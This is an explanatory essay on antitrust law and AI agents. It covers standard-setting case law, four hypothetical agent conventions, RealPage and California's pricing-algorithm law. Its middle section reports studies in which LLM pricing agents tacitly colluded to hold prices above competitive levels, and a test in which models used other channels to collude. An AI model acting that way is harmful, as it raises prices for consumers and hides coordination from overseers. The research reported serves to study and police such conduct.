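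In *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable even if it hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it, because the committee's officials had used ASME's reputation and ASME was in the best position to stop them. If the AAIF wrote a rule on retries, it would face the same risk whenever one of its working groups told a hotel that a startup's agent broke the rule. It could reduce the risk by keeping the startup's competitors out of the decision.

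The second case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), concerned the tubes that protect electrical wiring. Many state and local governments adopt the National Electrical Code as law, and the code approved steel tubes. A maker of plastic tubes proposed adding its product, and an expert panel agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting of the private association that publishes the code. Steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390.

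The steel companies argued that they had only been trying to influence legislation, which US competition law allows rivals to do together. The Supreme Court rejected this because the association was a private body whose members had financial reasons to restrict competition. The steel companies had followed the association's voting rules, but that was no defence because the rules hadn't prevented the abuse. The jury had awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million before the damages were tripled. Packing a meeting with supporters would have less effect at the IETF, which works by rough consensus.

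In the European case, the companies harmed their customers without excluding a rival. Modern diesel cars clean their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A bigger tank lets a car use more of the fluid between refills, but it takes up space and costs money. Five carmakers agreed on tank sizes over more than five years, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). Each could then be fairly sure the others wouldn't offer a noticeably cleaner car. The European Commission objected that the carmakers had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and had agreed not to compete on doing so.

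In July 2021 the Commission fined the carmakers €875 million, of which Volkswagen's group, including Audi and Porsche, owed about €500 million and BMW about €375 million, DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reported. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* notes that the Commission had never before treated a limit on technical development as a cartel, which is partly why the companies received a 20% reduction. The Commission objected to the companies agreeing on how well their cars would perform, but not to some of their joint work on how parts fitted together, such as a standard shape for the opening through which drivers refill the tank.

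For agents, this means that agreeing on a minimum is much safer than agreeing on a maximum. AI companies could agree that every agent will disclose at least that it is an AI, but they would be in trouble under competition law if they agreed to disclose no more than the EU AI Act requires.

### Testing four conventions

Suppose the leading AI developers agreed on four conventions and built them into the agents they sell to hotels and travellers. No court has ruled on any of these conventions, so the legal conclusions below are predictions.

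| Convention | Likely verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Say that you are an AI | Safe | It informs the other side and leaves firms free to compete |
| Wait an hour before repeating a refused request | Safe if it controls load, doubtful if it hinders price comparison | It limits how hard an agent can work for its user |
| Refuse agents that have no certificate | Doubtful | It can shut out competitors |
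| Never go below a rival agent's opening offer | Unlawful | It stops sellers from competing on price |

The disclosure rule gives hotels and travellers useful information at little cost. A company that sells undetectable agents would lose business, but a court is unlikely to think this harms customers much. The rule would become dangerous if hotels also agreed on how to use the information, for example by all charging AI agents 5% more.

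The retry rule restricts a feature developers compete on, because some travellers want a persistent agent. The developers could justify it by showing that repeated requests overload hotels' systems and that an hour is a reasonable wait. They would also have to explain why each hotel couldn't just limit requests on its own. Much depends on how the rule is worded. If it covers only repeats of a refused request, a traveller's agent can still ask 20 hotels for a price. If it also stops the agent from asking again after a hotel has cut its price, travellers will miss bargains, and hotels will have less reason to cut prices.

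A single hotel can usually turn away any agent it likes, although a company as powerful as Amazon has to be more careful. An agreement between many companies to turn agents away is riskier. US courts condemn some collective refusals outright, particularly when the group controls access to something its competitors need. Security might justify requiring a certificate, but the organisers would need published criteria, an affordable test, an appeal, and assessors who don't work for the applicant's rivals. Publishing the list of certified agents and letting each hotel decide would be safer.

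Under the fourth convention, if one hotel's agent first offers a traveller a room for €180, a competing hotel's agent can't offer less. This is price-fixing, even if it's written into a protocol. In 2015 an online seller pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the prices of posters on Amazon with his competitors, using software to carry out the agreement. The following year the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined a company called Trod £163,371 for agreeing with a rival not to undercut each other's posters on Amazon's British site. Trod and its rival had also used pricing software.

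Presenting the rule as a safety measure wouldn't make it lawful either. An American association of engineers once banned its members from competing on price because, it said, cheap work might be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, holding that competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

Hotels could be liable even if only their software supplier proposed the rule. In a Lithuanian case, the operator of an online booking system told travel agencies that it would cap their discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that courts could presume that agencies which knew about the message had gone along with it, unless they had distanced themselves, for example by objecting. A hotel that learns its agent won't undercut others should therefore complain or change the setting.

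### How pricing agents reach high prices on their own

Agents might also stop undercutting one another without anyone agreeing to it. Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple learning programs could do this. The programs used Q-learning, which means they tried different actions and kept a running score of how well each worked. They learned to charge high prices and to punish a competitor that cut its price, with the punishment fading over several rounds. But they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, and a competitor could exploit them easily, so it was unclear whether real businesses would use them.

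Language models don't need that practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or telling it that its competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

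In this market each item costs 1 to supply. Two firms in full competition would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. The agents consistently charged more than 1.47. When they were reminded in their instructions that a lower price usually sells more, their prices averaged 1.69. When the emphasis was on profit instead, their prices were higher and sometimes exceeded 1.92.

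The profits help explain why. Under the study's demand formula, two firms that both charge 1.92 earn about 34 each per round. If one cut its price to 1.66, it would earn about 41 in that round. If this started a price war that left both charging 1.47, each would then earn only about 22. The firm that cut its price would gain about 7 once and then lose about 12 in every later round.

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' notes used the term "price war", and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and ran them again. Prices rose substantially. In a later test, they told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should have made a quick price cut more attractive. The average price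 hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars more often.

The problem persists in newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and found an average price of 1.79, about 22% above the competitive level. In a 2025 follow-up, they had found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in other models, including some from Anthropic and Google. Agents can also divide up a market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents choosing how much of several products to sell tended to specialise in different ones.

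Most of these experiments used similar agents, but real competitors may use different models and data. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences matter, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made some agents patient by telling them to maximise profit over a long period, and others short-sighted by telling them to maximise it over a short period.

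| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one with a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
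| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Patience matters because a price cut raises profit immediately and the punishment comes later. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, a price cut that started a permanent price war would be profitable only for an agent that valued each round's profit at less than about 40% of the previous round's. Data matters because an agent can't punish a price cut it doesn't notice. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed, so the difference in size didn't help customers as one might expect.

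These results give some reason to worry about conventions that make agents more alike. Suppose every hotel's agent had to publish its current prices in one common format. Travellers could compare prices more easily, but hotels' agents could also spot and respond to a price cut within seconds. The risk would be greatest in a small town with two or three hotels. Keppo and colleagues' result for five sellers suggests that prices would stay close to the competitive level in a city with dozens of independent hotels.

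None of the experiments measured prices in real markets. Letting agents talk could also increase collusion. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Andon Labs in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Protocols such as A2A let agents exchange free text, so competing hotels' agents could in principle do the same. Instructions may help, since Keppo and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-5-mini, responded when explicitly told to avoid collusion.

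### RealPage and California's law

High prices alone don't break US or EU law on agreements. A US claimant has to prove a meeting of minds, and EU law requires an agreement or at least some deliberate coordination. Two hotels that separately buy pricing agents and tell them to maximise profit may therefore be acting lawfully, even if guests pay as much as they would to a cartel. Legal cases so far have concentrated on competitors feeding confidential data into the same software, which is easier to prove.

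The best-known case involves RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice sued it in 2024 and settled in November 2025. Daniel Glad, who leads the department's criminal enforcement of competition law, described the terms in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. He said RealPage can use only rental data that is at least 12 months old and can't report rents for any area smaller than a state. It can still sell pricing software, but it must accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the continuing case against landlords.

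The remedy fits Keppo and colleagues' findings quite well, because it makes it harder for each landlord to see the others' current prices. It wouldn't have affected the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments, because those agents saw only their competitor's public prices.

Courts disagree about how much a claimant has to show. Glad contrasts a Seattle case, in which a court let a per se claim over rental software proceed, with two casino hotel cases that courts dismissed. The hotel claimants hadn't adequately alleged that the hotels had agreed with one another, rather than each buying the same product. In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld one of those dismissals, in the case about Las Vegas hotels.

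California changed its law in response to such cases. Since 1 January 2026, Assembly Bill 325 has banned using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The term covers any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence a price or another commercial term. The law also bans coercing someone into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends, and makes it easier for claimants to get past the first stage of a lawsuit.

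If a developer supplied agents to several Californian hotels and penalised any hotel that overrode its prices, the ban on coercion could apply without proof that the hotels had agreed with one another. But the law probably wouldn't cover two hotels whose agents independently learned to avoid price wars. Legislators could try to close that gap by banning the outcome, but they would then have to distinguish an agent that colludes from one that charges more because a festival is in town.

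### What the authorities have said about AI

American officials have been fairly clear about agents that fix prices. Glad said that intent depends on the person who decides to use the system, and warned that "the model did it" isn't an adequate defence. He specifically raised the possibility of agents coordinating with other conspirators' agents, but stressed that he wasn't announcing a theory for future charges. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* points out that courts haven't tested criminal liability for using pricing algorithms. Logs could make cases easier to prove, since agents record far more than people who meet in person.

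The FTC and the Department of Justice have given much less help to companies that want to know what they can safely agree on. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, they did so partly because the guidelines, which dated from 2000, didn't deal with AI and pricing algorithms. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover. It is unclear whether they have since published a draft.

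The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee. The company that uses it controls it, and can't escape liability by arguing that the algorithm chose the price. In July 2024, the Commission, the CMA and the two US agencies warned in a joint statement on AI that competitors could use algorithms to share sensitive information or fix prices. These texts are general, and don't explain how competition law would apply to a retry limit or a certificate for agents.

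Since 2023 the CMA has invited companies to discuss proposed environmental agreements with it informally, and it doesn't expect to fine those that follow its advice. This could be a model for agents' conduct, as a similar offer would let developers check a draft rule with the CMA before building it into their software.

### Does the law deter useful safety agreements?

The leading AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so that they can slow AI development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The legal argument also affects much smaller agreements, such as a rule for booking agents.

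The case for an exemption is that legal uncertainty may deter companies from cooperating on safety. A company that slows development alone may lose customers to its rivals, but if it agrees a slowdown with them, it risks prosecution and triple damages. In September, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) described a lawsuit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Even if the claim fails, defending against it will cost money, and other companies may decide not to discuss safety at all. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, wants the new US guidelines to include safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

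Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. The Trump administration replied that they were digging a moat, as Law360's headline indicates. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity in asking for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. The venture capital firm a16z (2026), which invests in startups, also wants safe harbours, but not ones that let large firms abuse standard-setting to exclude small competitors.

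Others think the companies already have enough freedom. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a competition lawyer, argues that several existing routes allow collective safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Rivals can also jointly ask a government to impose a rule. The Supreme Court explained in the steel case that companies that urge valid government action are immune from liability for the restrictions that result. Governments are therefore better placed than firms and standards bodies to impose useful rules, such as a ban on uncertified agents, that would seriously restrict competition.

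The critics have the better argument on ordinary rules of conduct. Competitors have developed MCP, A2A and Poppy together in public, and nothing suggests that competition law is the reason those protocols contain so little about retries or bluffing. The companies have a stronger case on a slowdown, because agreeing to one would resemble the carmakers' agreement to limit what they developed. But a broad exemption would be dangerous, since the carmakers could also have described their smaller tanks as a sensible compromise.

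As a narrower solution, developers could submit a specific proposal to the Department of Justice, which can state in a "business review letter" whether it intends to challenge the proposal. A letter on a one-hour retry limit would probably reassure most developers. But private claimants, such as the subscribers' lawyers, could still sue, and only Congress could protect the companies from such suits.
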